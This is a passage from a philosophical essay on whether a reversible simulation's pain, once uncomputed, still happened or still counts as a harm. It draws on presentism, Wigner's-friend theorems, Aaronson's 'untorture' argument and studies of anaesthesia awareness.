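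Theodore Sider objected in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001) that Bigelow's proposal is a kind of cheating. Ordinary properties, such as mass and shape, describe what a thing is like now, whereas Bigelow's seem to exist only to supply presentists with the truths they need. Prior instead treated "it was the case that" as basic, needing nothing further to make such statements true. Critics reply that truths about the past would then depend on nothing. On either approach, though, the pain remains a past fact after its traces have gone.

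A presentist could instead say that the past includes only what the present still implies. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz took this position in "On Determinism", which began as his 1922 address as rector of the University of Warsaw. He thought that some future events do not yet have causes and are, for now, merely possible. He argued for treating the past the same way, so that a past fact is actual only while it still has effects. Once even an omniscient mind couldn't infer the fact from the present, he held, it is no longer correct to say that it took place, only that it was possible.

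Łukasiewicz welcomed this consequence. He wrote that everyone's life contains moments of suffering and worse ones of guilt, and that we would be glad to erase them from existence as well as from memory. He thought we may believe that they are erased once their effects have ended, perhaps only after our deaths. His view does allow cancellation in the full sense, because a statement that was once true stops being true.

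The objection to this view is that the guilty could take the same comfort from it. If someone could remove every effect of a murder, the murder would become a mere possibility, and it would no longer be true that there had been a victim. It is hard to believe that what a person went through depends on how long its effects last. If the simulated person is in pain at 12:03, her pain is real for her then, and erasing its effects later doesn't seem to change that.

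Even by Łukasiewicz's own standard, little of the past may be erasable. He believed that causal chains can begin and effects can die out, but if the laws are one-to-one, an omniscient mind could work backward from the complete present to everything that ever happened. It could infer the run at noon from the operator's timer, S0 and the program, so the pain would still belong to the actual past. Only a run in superposition escapes this inference, and in that case it is unclear whether there was ever a definite fact to infer.

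In *The Reality of the Past* (1969), Dummett examined an anti-realist who argues that people learn the past tense by learning what counts as evidence for statements about the past, so they have no idea what it would be for such a statement to be true when nothing could ever count in its favour. On this view, if nothing could ever support "she was in pain", then it isn't true.

What Dummett called the truth-value link between tenses is a problem for anti-realism about the past. If "she is in pain" is true at 12:03, then "she was in pain at 12:03" ought to be true at 12:20, whatever has happened to the evidence since. An anti-realist can reply that nobody can compare the two times from outside. On this view, one should agree at 12:03 that the later statement will be true, but at 12:20 one has only the evidence available then. This avoids a contradiction only if nobody at 12:20 may appeal to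 what was plain at 12:03. Dummett later moved away from anti-realism, allowing in *Truth and the Past* (2004) that a statement about the past can be true if someone suitably placed at the time could have confirmed it. If the simulated person is conscious, she is herself suitably placed to confirm that she is in pain.

### Undoing an observation

Physicists have studied a version of this question about erasing an observation rather than suffering. In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who has looked at a quantum object but has not yet told him the result. If quantum theory applies to her, Wigner has to describe her as being in a superposition of having seen one result and having seen another. He found this absurd because it seemed to mean she was in suspended animation until he asked. He concluded that conscious beings must play a special role in quantum mechanics.

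Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory*, proposed a way to test this, in which Wigner reverses the friend's observation but she keeps a note that she made it. Suppose the object is a particle whose spin is in an equal superposition of up and down. After she looks, the combined state is

(|up⟩|saw up⟩ + |down⟩|saw down⟩)/√2

She now changes a separate bit from 0 to 1, to record that she has seen one definite result, without recording which. According to Andrew M, who discusses the experiment on The Philosophy Forum, she makes the same change in both branches. The note therefore doesn't distinguish them. Wigner undoes her observation, and the final state is

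(|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2 × |ready⟩ × |1⟩

The friend is ready to look again, the spin is back in its superposition, and the note still reads 1. If she had written "up" or "down", the note would have acted like leftover working data and kept the superposition from returning. Wigner can check for the superposition by applying a Hadamard gate to the spin and measuring it. He always gets the same result if the superposition is back, but gets each result half the time if her observation made the spin definitely up or down.

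Deutsch took this as a test of Everett's theory against theories in which observation leaves only one outcome. The test assumes that a friend under such complete control can still observe something. Her note doesn't show that she can, because it reads 1 in both branches, and a single gate that always flips the bit would produce the same note without an observer.

Her note doesn't show how an experience could survive the removal of all its traces either, because the note is itself a trace. It records that she looked but not what she saw. Uncomputing a run instead removes the evidence that it took place, while its content can still be recovered. The simulated person in the electron experiment couldn't leave even a note that she had been in pain without destroying the interference.

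### Whether her earlier perception is still a fact

Allard Guérin, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A no-go theorem for the persistent reality of Wigner's friend's perception*, asked whether the friend can treat what she saw earlier as a fact once Wigner has interfered with her. She looks at the spin and remembers the result. Wigner then measures her and the spin together, and afterwards her memory again reads either "up" or "down". The theorem shows that three plausible assumptions can't all hold for every measurement Wigner might make:

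- There is a joint probability for each pair of results, such as "up" before and "down" after.
- Quantum theory without collapse gives the right probabilities for her memory at each of the two times.
- The joint probabilities depend linearly on the spin's initial state, so that tossing a coin to choose between two preparations gives the average of their probabilities.

A numerical example shows the conflict. Let Wigner's two possible outcomes correspond to

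|1⟩ = a|up, saw up⟩ + b|down, saw down⟩

|2⟩ = b|up, saw up⟩ − a|down, saw down⟩

with a² = 0.8, b² = 0.2 and both numbers positive. After outcome 1, her memory reads "up" with probability 0.8, and after outcome 2 with probability 0.2.

| Spin at the start | Chance of Wigner's outcome 1 | Chance that her memory then reads "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Equal superposition (plus sign) | 0.9 | 0.74 |

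If the spin starts in the superposition, she first sees "up" half the time. The first two rows then suggest that her later memory will read "up" with a probability of ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.5, but quantum theory gives 0.74. Under the third assumption, she can't explain the difference by saying that seeing "up" has different consequences when the spin started in a superposition. A spin that starts down never gives a first result of "up", so under a linear rule any joint probability with "up" as the first result can depend only on how much "up" the initial state contains.

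The assumptions are compatible if Wigner asks his friend what she saw, in which case her memory stays the same. They are also compatible if a² and b² are both one half, but then her memory changes with a probability of one half, even when Wigner's measurement leaves the quantum state of her laboratory unchanged.

Physicists disagree about which assumption to drop. Allard Guérin and colleagues suggest that Everett's followers would deny that a joint probability exists, since without decoherence nothing connects a particular version of the friend at one time to a particular version at the other. If observation really collapses the quantum state, as some theories hold, the probabilities in the table are wrong. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, her memory has a definite value throughout, and the joint probabilities are not linear. Allard Guérin and colleagues also raise the possibility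 that the friend before and the friend after are two different agents, though they consider this hard to accept because the two share so many memories.

None of this shows that her first perception didn't occur. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, it was as definite as the second. The theorem also assumes that she perceives something at each time, and its conclusions are about probabilities, so it can't show whether a system that someone controls this completely has experiences.

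It is an even weaker argument against the simulated person having felt pain, because it applies only if Wigner leaves the friend with a second, possibly different result. If he cleanly reverses her observation, her memory reads "ready" every time. The joint probability of "up, then ready" is then just the probability of "up", and the three assumptions are consistent. The theorem is therefore compatible with the friend having seen a definite result and then lost all memory of it. A functionalist would say the same about the ten minutes of pain.

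### An AI whose thoughts someone can reverse

Experiments with a distant partner provide a stronger argument against definite facts about erased observations. *Towards violations* and other recent work call the relevant combination of assumptions Local Friendliness. *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) proved that Local Friendliness conflicts with quantum theory if someone can manipulate an observer's quantum state. The accompanying experiment used the path of a single photon as the friend, which few people would count as an observer.

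In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) proposed a friend who is harder to dismiss, an AI of human-level intelligence called QUALL-E. It runs on a quantum computer so that an experimenter can reverse its thoughts. QUALL-E and a distant experimenter, Bob, each receive one of two entangled particles, which share a single quantum state. QUALL-E measures its particle and has a thought about the result, c, which is +1 or −1. A second experimenter, Alice, then randomly chooses either to ask QUALL-E what it saw and record the answer as her own result, a, or to undo its observation and measure in a different way. Bob also chooses between two measurements and gets a result, b.

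The argument uses four philosophical assumptions, which *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) restates:

- **Local Agency:** a random choice is not correlated with relevant events that it could not have influenced without a signal faster than light.
- **Physicalism:** thoughts depend on physical processes that take place somewhere in particular.
- **Ego Absolutism:** my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, not real only relative to someone.
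- **Friendliness:** anyone who shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine has thoughts, and the thoughts they communicate are as real as mine.

If these are all true, c has a definite value in every run, including the runs in which Alice erases it, and it can't depend on what she or Bob chooses. This limits the results they can get. Write E(x, y) for the average of a × b when Alice makes choice x and Bob makes choice y, with x = 1 meaning that she asks QUALL-E. Then

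E(1,1) + E(1,2) + E(2,1) − E(2,2) ≤ 2

Quantum theory allows this sum to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. If the experiment exceeded 2, at least one of the four assumptions would be false. Two further assumptions are technological: that a digital computer can run a human-level AI and that large, fast quantum computers are possible.

It would be too quick to conclude that QUALL-E's erased thoughts never existed, because there are other ways out. Wiseman and colleagues discuss six approaches to quantum theory, each of which gives up a different assumption:

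| Approach | Assumption it gives up | What becomes of the erased thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables, such as Bohm's theory | Local Agency | It can have been definite, but distant choices can affect results |
| Many worlds with a single mind | Physicalism | The physical process doesn't settle what the mind experiences |
| Relativist interpretations | Ego Absolutism | It was real relative to QUALL-E, but not absolutely |
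| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness | QUALL-E's thoughts need not be as real as ours |
| Penrose's approach | Human-level AI on a digital computer | No such AI can have it |
| Thinking causes collapse | Universal quantum computing | It was real, and nobody could have erased it |

Aaronson's proposal implies that an AI could match a human in conversation and still have no experiences, so it counts as a rejection of Friendliness. A violation would be compatible with his view, but equally compatible with Bohm's theory, which allows QUALL-E's erased thought to have been as definite as anyone's.

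The theorem is also about thoughts, not feelings. Wiseman and colleagues avoid the word "consciousness" because they don't want to argue about what it is, or speculate about whether QUALL-E has impressions and sensations like ours. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, suggests that the reasons they give for their assumptions support them only if "thoughtfulness" means consciousness, or conscious thoughtfulness. This seems right at least for Friendliness. People are reluctant to deny that a friend's thoughts are real because they believe someone is having them, not because the friend scores well on tests. Kent also argues that the proof needs the further assumption that the number of thoughtful agents doesn't vary between phases of the experiment.

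The full test is a long way off. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, says the parties would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that far, which gives the AI a little time to think before a signal could arrive. Neither the necessary quantum computer nor the human-level AI existed in 2024, though the case study describes both as technically feasible within decades. As a first step, *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports violations on small quantum computers, though with loopholes. Even a perfect result would not settle whether pain that was later uncomputed had been felt.

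### Who had the experience

Steane would not call QUALL-E an observer, because he reserves the word "observation" for outcomes that nobody can erase in this way. He thinks people are entitled to say "this is the outcome that happened" if that statement correctly predicts everything anyone will ever observe. Whether something happened can therefore depend on the distant future. He points out that the exact position of a black hole's horizon also depends on what falls in later, and that the theory of black holes is still useful.

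Steane leaves open whether a reversed experience still happened. He thinks all human experience so far has almost certainly involved irreversible processes, so it gives no evidence about what a reversible process would be like. He then imagines that a process produces a conscious experience and someone completely reverses the process, leaving no physical evidence of the experience. He asks who, at the end, can be said to have had it. He suggests that this may already have happened to all of us many times. If so, those experiences have had no influence on who we are now, and he finds it debatable whether we would be right to point to someone's body and say that this person had them.

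His puzzle is about the person at the end, though, and the pain happened before then. Someone who believes that people persist through shared memories may well deny that the simulated person at S0 is the person who suffered. But in minute nine there was someone who remembered minute eight and wanted the pain to stop. If she was conscious, she had that experience, even if it is difficult to assign it to anyone at S0.

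Steane adds that manipulating a conscious being in order to erase its experience is "deeply problematic from an ethical point of view", but he doesn't explain why. If the manipulation wrongs anyone, it most plausibly wrongs the person who was there while the experience lasted, since the being at S0 doesn't remember what she lost. That would mean that erasing the traces of the experience did not make that person unreal.

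## Whether a harm can be cancelled after it is done

After every trace of a simulated person's pain is gone, it may still be true that she suffered, but her pain may matter less than other pain because someone has restored her exact earlier state. Aaronson hinted at this in a short argument about what makes killing and torture wrong, where he wondered whether an operator could "untorture" a program.

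### Aaronson's moral argument

When Aaronson answered the charge that his proposal was immoral, he relied on an operator's ability to undo whatever she does to a reversible program. On a quantum computer she could kill it and revive it, then do both once more "for good measure". Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Killing and torturing are wrong because nobody can reverse their effects.
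2. An operator can reverse whatever she does to a reversible system.
3. Killing or torturing a reversible system is therefore not wrong in the usual way.

Aaronson raised much of this as questions, and he may not hold the first premise without qualification. The argument is only interesting if it still works when the system is conscious, because if the system feels nothing, nobody is wronged and there is no harm to reverse.

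The first premise is plausible for death. Death is bad for someone largely because it takes away the rest of her life. If a surgeon stops a patient's heart for an operation and restarts it an hour later, the patient has lost an hour, and nobody calls the surgeon a killer. If an operator deletes a simulated person and then restores her from a backup, she is in a similar position, although she also loses whatever she learned after the backup.

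It is doubtful that the harm of pain can be cancelled afterwards, because most of what is bad about ten minutes of agony is how it feels during those ten minutes. Nightmares and injuries afterwards make it worse, but torture guaranteed to cause neither would still be torture. Repeating the act, as in Aaronson's "for good measure", shows how killing differs from torture. Killing and reviving a program twice leaves it no worse off than doing so once, but if it can feel, torturing it and reversing the torture twice puts it through the agony twice.

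In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a forum discussion of the talk, one participant was less sure that the two cases differ. The participant wanted to count as conscious even as a simulation that someone could run backward, but noted that death had already lost most of its meaning under reversibility, and that perhaps another basic concept could too. That is a fair reason for caution, but permanence is part of the idea of death, as the case of Schrödinger's cat showed, and not part of the idea of pain.

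The second premise relies on what an operator can do, but if reversal makes a moral difference, it should be because it takes place. Suppose an operator runs the ten minutes, leaves the machine at Sn and never returns. By this argument she has done nothing wrong in the usual way, because she could have reversed everything, even though nobody ever does.

Resuna, who had called it cowardly to count only suffering that leaves evidence, also reminded Aaronson that the real world is built on "uncountable terrors", with trillions of conscious beings dying horribly. Aaronson could accept all of those as real, because their traces are still somewhere in the universe. Resuna's protest works better against the moral argument, since if a wrong is cancelled once its effects are gone, the wrongdoer is the person best placed to cancel it.

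Resuna also imagined computing someone's next brain state many times, from slightly different starting points, and keeping only the happiest result. Someone who accepts the first premise for death can say that the person did not die many times over, or not in a way that matters much, because a version of her carries on. But if some of the discarded runs were miserable, keeping the happiest one does not help the person in those runs.

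### Five ways of dealing with a harm

"Untorture" makes it sound as if there were a single opposite of torturing someone. In fact there are at least five different things an operator might do about the simulated person's pain:

| Response | Example | Pain she has been through |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | Rewrite the program before the run so that nothing hurts | None |
| End it | Halt the machine after three minutes | Three minutes |
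| Make her forget it | Restore S0 from a backup after ten minutes | Ten minutes |
| Compensate her | Follow the ten minutes with something good | Ten minutes |
| Cancel it | Do something afterwards that stops the ten minutes from counting as bad | Ten minutes, with no weight |

Uncomputing a simulation certainly erases its memory of the pain. On an isolated quantum computer, it also removes the traces that would remain after a patient forgets or a program is restored. Showing that it cancels the pain requires a separate argument.

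Pain doesn't consist in the absence of something that the operator can later return, so reversing a simulation doesn't cancel it. This is easy to overlook because reversing an ordinary loss often comes close to cancelling it. If a bank takes £500 from the wrong account and puts it back before the customer notices, she has little to complain about, because the harm was being without the money. But if she couldn't pay for a taxi that night, she was still stranded, and returning the money doesn't change that. Pain is like being stranded in this respect.

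### Worse off afterwards, or a worse life

Whether the ten minutes harmed the simulated person depends on what counts as harm. On one account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off afterwards than she would otherwise have been. When the machine is back at S0, she is in exactly the state she would have been in if it had never run. So on this account, the ten minutes did not harm her, however bad they were.

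On another account, an act harms someone if her life as a whole goes worse because of it. Suppose she goes on from S0 to live a simulated life worth 10,000 units of well-being, and the ten minutes were worth −10:

| | Without the ten minutes | With the ten minutes, then reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Her life from S0 onward | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Her life as a whole | 10,000 | 9,990 |

The whole-life figure assumes that she suffers during the forward run and feels nothing during the backward run. If she suffered equally in both, the figure would be 9,980.

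Judging harm only by its aftermath gives the wrong answer in much simpler cases. If someone drugs a colleague's coffee and gives him a blinding headache that wears off completely after an hour, he is no worse off by the evening, but he has still been harmed. A defender of this view could reply that he was worse off during the hour, but the simulated person was also worse off during the ten minutes.

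The whole-life account has its own problem if nobody ever runs her again. Her entire life then consists of ten minutes of pain, and it is hard to say that it went worse than it otherwise would have, because without the run she would have had no life at all. One solution is to drop the comparison. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues in "Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?" (2004) that causing someone pain is enough to harm her, even if she would not have existed otherwise. This fits the case better, since the pain does not seem more acceptable just because she experienced nothing else.

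The whole-life account also assumes that the person in the run is the same as the person who exists after the return to S0. If they are different people, the harm belongs to the person in the run, and she can't be better off just because nobody afterwards retains any trace of her ten minutes.

### Pain that patients forget

The closest real case to undoing suffering by uncomputing it is pain that hospital patients forget. In "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978), Daniel Dennett imagined surgeons giving patients curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't dull pain, together with a drug that later wipes out all memory of the operation. Few people would accept this mixture in place of an anaesthetic, even though patients who took it would lie still during surgery and have no complaints afterwards. A review in Inside Story of Kate Cole-Adams's book *Anaesthesia* raises the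 possibility that real anaesthetics work partly in this way, by blocking the memory of severe pain.

Savulescu's *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* retells a related case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A patient must undergo an excruciating operation without anaesthetic, and afterwards receives a drug that makes her forget it. In Parfit's original, she wakes up not knowing whether she had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in her place would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, although that would mean nine more hours of agony in their lives.

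The patient's preference shows only that people care more about pain that is still to come, not that forgotten pain hardly matters. A week earlier, she would have chosen the one-hour operation. Parfit also noticed that the preference weakens when the pain is somebody else's. An exile who learns that his mother suffered terribly for months before she died is not much comforted that her suffering is over. The operator of a simulation is in the exile's position because the pain is not her own, so she can't appeal to the patient's relief.

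Doctors can test whether something like this happens during real operations by using the isolated forearm technique. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) traces the technique to the anaesthetist Tunstall in the 1970s. Once the patient is under, the anaesthetist inflates a pressure cuff around one arm and then injects the drug that paralyses the muscles. The cuff keeps the drug out of that forearm, so the patient can still squeeze a hand when asked.

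Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, used this technique on 338 patients aged 18 to 40, shortly after a doctor put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Thirty-seven (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), the patients came from ten hospitals in six countries, and nearly half of those who responded also signalled that they were in pain. None of the responders remembered the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery. An earlier multicentre study, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), found responses in 12 of 260 adults (4.6%). Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to report pain, and none of the 253 patients questioned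 afterwards recalled anything from the operation.

A squeeze doesn't prove that anyone was suffering. Pandit points out that these patients rarely move the free hand on their own to attract attention, and that patients given no paralysing drug never respond to commands, even when they are moving in response to the surgery. He suggests that paralysis itself partly rouses the brain, because the brain sends out commands to move and doesn't get the expected feedback. He doesn't treat movement as a sign of consciousness. But Lennertz and colleagues also tried nonsense statements, and thirteen patients responded only to the command while four responded only to the nonsense, so some of them probably understood what they heard. Squeezing twice to answer a question about pain also takes more understanding than a reflex does.

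Clearer evidence comes from just before patients lose consciousness. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, often burns as it enters the vein. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* (Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,043 patients at a Belgian hospital, of whom 676 (65%) reacted to the injection. The next day only 102 (9.8%) remembered any pain, though they typically rated it 7 out of 10. Some of the reactions may have been reflexes, such as pulling a hand away. But 130 patients complained out loud, and although 116 of them remembered no pain the next day, it would be strange to conclude that the injection had not hurt them.

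Bellouni and colleagues suggest that remembered pain may matter more to patients than brief reactions, and question whether doctors need to prevent injection pain in everyone. Their approach may be a sensible use of a hospital's time if the pain lasts a few seconds and many of the reactions are reflexes. Giving priority to remembered pain would be alarming as a general principle, because a hospital could then improve its results by giving patients a drug that makes them forget. Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, note that conscious sedation already tends in this direction, since it reliably makes patients forget, while pain relief is secondary and often incomplete.

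A patient asked philosophers about a colonoscopy during which he had apparently been in extreme pain, though he remembered nothing of it. Kind (2011) answered that pain still counts as pain if the person later forgets it. Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* proposes that doctors put the question to patients beforehand and let them judge by their own philosophical views. This is good advice for a colonoscopy, but a simulated person can't be asked before the simulation starts because she doesn't exist yet. Even if she remembers agreeing to the experiment before someone scanned her brain, she may want to withdraw in the second minute, and telling her that she won't remember it doesn't address her wish to stop.

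The comparison with anaesthesia is limited because a patient's body keeps traces that uncomputing would remove. In the 2017 study, half of those who responded showed signs of a physical stress reaction, compared with 2.4% of the others. *General Anesthesia* adds that patients who recall nothing may still have implicit memories, which affect them without their knowing it. Traces also remain outside the body, in the surgeon's memory and in the heat the patient gave off to the room. Someone who thinks that pain needs lasting traces to be real can therefore accept these findings and still deny that the simulated person suffered.

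But these traces aren't what makes the patients' pain seem bad. A doctor who learned that a patient had been in agony for an hour would be sorry without needing to know how much the room had warmed. The simulated person's case is stronger than the patients' in one respect, because she forms memories normally throughout her ten minutes and the machine removes them only later. Some anaesthetics stop memories from forming, and one might suspect that a patient who can't retain anything from one second to the next isn't having much of an experience. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes this effect on memory as separable from sedation in mice without a particular receptor component. The anaesthetic etomidate no longer impaired their memory, although it sedated them as much as ordinary mice.

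### Making it up with joy

Aaronson offers to make it up to the victims with simulated joy. In his view, a reversible simulation can't feel pain, but then it can't feel joy either, and the joy would compensate no one. The offer is still a reasonable precaution, because if he is wrong about the pain, the simulation could also feel the joy.

However, the insurance would fail if the experimenter uncomputed the joy, which he might have to do to leave no trace. Anyone who thinks reversing pain cancels it should think the same about joy.

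Aaronson said that he would give the victims their joy "in both of the slits", and there is a physical reason for this. Suppose the suffering occurs only if the electron takes the upper slit. If the joy also occurred only there, any lasting effect it left would reveal the electron's path and destroy the interference. The experimenter therefore has to provide the same joy whichever slit the electron takes. The victim would have received that joy even if nobody had hurt her, so it looks more like a gift than compensation.

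It is also unclear who receives it. When an accident victim gets damages, she remembers the accident and can decide whether the money is enough. The operator has two ways of giving the simulated person something similar:

- Continue from Sn, so that she remembers the ten minutes and knows why her luck has changed.
- Return to S0 and start a pleasant run from there, so that the joy goes to someone who remembers no pain.

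Continuing from Sn resembles ordinary compensation but requires giving up the reversal. Starting again from S0 gives joy to someone who, as far as she can tell, was never hurt. The person who was begging for it to stop in minute nine has no later moments in which things get better. If people persist through memory, the compensation goes to someone other than the person who suffered.

### Reversing, stopping or never starting

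An operator who doesn't know whether the backward run hurts still has to decide what to do with the machine. The table below compares never running the simulation, running it and stopping at Sn, and running it and then reversing it. It uses made-up units in which a painful forward run counts as −10. Each row is for a different possible answer about what she feels.

| If this is true | Never run | Run and stop | Run and reverse |
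|---|---|---|---|
| She has no experiences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She feels only the forward run | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Both runs are bad | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| The backward run has the opposite value | 0 | −10 | −10 + 10 = 0 |
| Full reversal means that there was no suffering | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Never running the simulation is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. An operator who cares only about what the simulated person feels can therefore decide not to run it without taking a view about consciousness. She needs such a view only if the run has some other benefit, such as answering a medical question, or if someone has already started it.

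If the machine is already at Sn, she has to choose between stopping and reversing. Let b be the probability that both runs are bad, o the probability that the backward run has the opposite value, and r the probability that full reversal means there was no suffering. On average, reversing is then better than stopping by

10 × (o + r − b)

So reversing is better only if o + r is greater than b. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to no experience, 35% to the forward run only, 15% to both runs being bad, 2% to the opposite value and 8% to full reversal. Stopping has an expected value of −6 and reversing has one of −6.5, so she should stop.

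Aaronson's proposal belongs in the top row, because his answer to wolfgang treated the mere possibility of reversal as the sign that nobody was conscious. In that row, stopping does no harm either, and reversing gains nothing. The last row is for people who think the actual reversal makes the difference. Putting Aaronson there would make r fairly large for anyone who takes him seriously. If the operator above had given 8% to the last row because of Aaronson and moves 6 points of it to the top, stopping has an expected value of −5.4, while reversing stays at −6.5.

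The last row does not apply to a desktop computer, because traces of the run remain in the room whatever the machine does. The only reason left to run the simulation backward for her sake would be the weak hope that the backward run feels good.

If the operator wants the simulated person back at S0 without the memory, the operator can restore her from a backup. This spares her any suffering in the backward run and gives up only the benefits in the last two rows. If the run is still in progress, stopping it early is even better, because halting after three minutes leaves −3 instead of −10 on any view that counts only the forward run.

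The table assumes that the machine runs the simulation forward once and then backward once. Bennett's memory-saving method would cause much more pain, because it handles an eight-minute simulation in 54 runs of one-minute segments, and each run includes a forward pass. Even if the person feels nothing during the backward passes, they would go through 54 minutes of pain instead of eight.

### Whether a later good offsets an earlier harm

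The zero in the fourth row comes from adding −10 and +10, which assumes that a pleasure can cancel a pain. People accept that trade for themselves, for example when they run a marathon for the satisfaction of finishing. It is less clear that one person may make it for another. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from an aeroplane onto people he can't reach any other way. The gold hits one of them and breaks his arm. The injured man ends up richer and may be glad it happened, but he still seems to have a complaint, because nobody asked him and the gold wasn't saving him from anything worse.

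Karl Popper held that pleasure can't outweigh pain from a moral point of view, least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. Someone who agrees with him will put less than +10 in the fourth row. If a unit of later pleasure makes up for only a fraction k of a unit of pain, reversing beats stopping on average by

10 × (ko + r − b)

If k is one half, the backward run leaves her with a total of −5. If k is zero, the backward run adds nothing, and the fourth row is no reason to reverse the machine.

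Good experiences after a harm are still worthwhile. If the simulated person has already suffered and will continue from Sn, the operator should make what follows as good as she can. But it would be a mistake to plan the suffering on the grounds that good experiences will follow. An uneventful life and a life of ten minutes of agony and ten of bliss can both add up to zero, yet a person could reasonably object if someone swapped the first for the second without asking her.

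### What an operator may do

If the simulated person has no experiences, the operator may do anything to her, with or without a promise to uncompute the simulation. The only reasons for restraint are then doubt about the theory that she has no experiences and worry about the character of someone who enjoys mistreating her.

If the simulated person feels only the forward run, then running it needs the same kind of justification as hurting anyone else for ten minutes, and uncomputing it is morally neutral. In the forum discussion of Aaronson's talk, one participant imagined simulating someone in a room with a sheet of paper that tells her to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. When she finishes, the operator copies out the proof and reverses everything else. Nobody tortures her, but on this view she has done what may be years of work for someone who then removes her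 from the world, and the reversal does not compensate her.

If the forward and backward runs are both bad, uncomputing is itself a harm, and the operator should delete the final state or restore from a backup instead. Quantum algorithms often have to uncompute, and an engineer could not use a suffering mind as one step of an algorithm that does without hurting it twice. Even querying a Vaidman brain would involve a backward run whenever the simulation ran and the answer was "no".

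If running a simulation backward gives its experiences the opposite value, an operator could make up for someone's pain by uncomputing it. But supporters of this view may not want to accept that uncomputing a delightful afternoon would put the person through an equally dreadful one. The operator would have to check how the person had felt before uncomputing a simulation.

The view that full reversal removes the suffering is the most dangerous, because it would permit an operator to start a run that would be torture if left alone, provided she intends to uncompute it later. Until she does, the moral status of her act depends on whether the power stays on, whether her colleagues interfere and whether she changes her mind. If 1% of such runs fail before the reversal is complete, we should expect ten in every 1,000 to have been torture.

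The licence would permit less than it first appears to. A torturer who watches the simulation or talks to his victim keeps a record of what happened, so the run isn't fully reversed unless someone reverses him too. The mathematician's proof would also be a record. Strictly speaking, an operator could claim that a run involved no suffering only if he learned nothing from it, which would leave him little reason to run it.

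However, the strict reading may not hold, since Aaronson was willing to disregard a single escaped photon. If a few bits don't matter, an interrogator could simulate a suspect under torture, copy one bit recording whether she confessed, uncompute the rest and claim that nobody had been hurt. He could repeat this a thousand times with different methods.

Nobody could check the operator's account, because a machine that had run and uncomputed a million simulations of torture would look the same to an inspector as one that had been left switched off. The victims couldn't testify either. People who torture humans have also avoided leaving evidence. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali documents how police and soldiers turned to methods that leave no marks when journalists and human rights monitors began to watch them. Those methods made torture easier to deny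 but didn't make it less painful.
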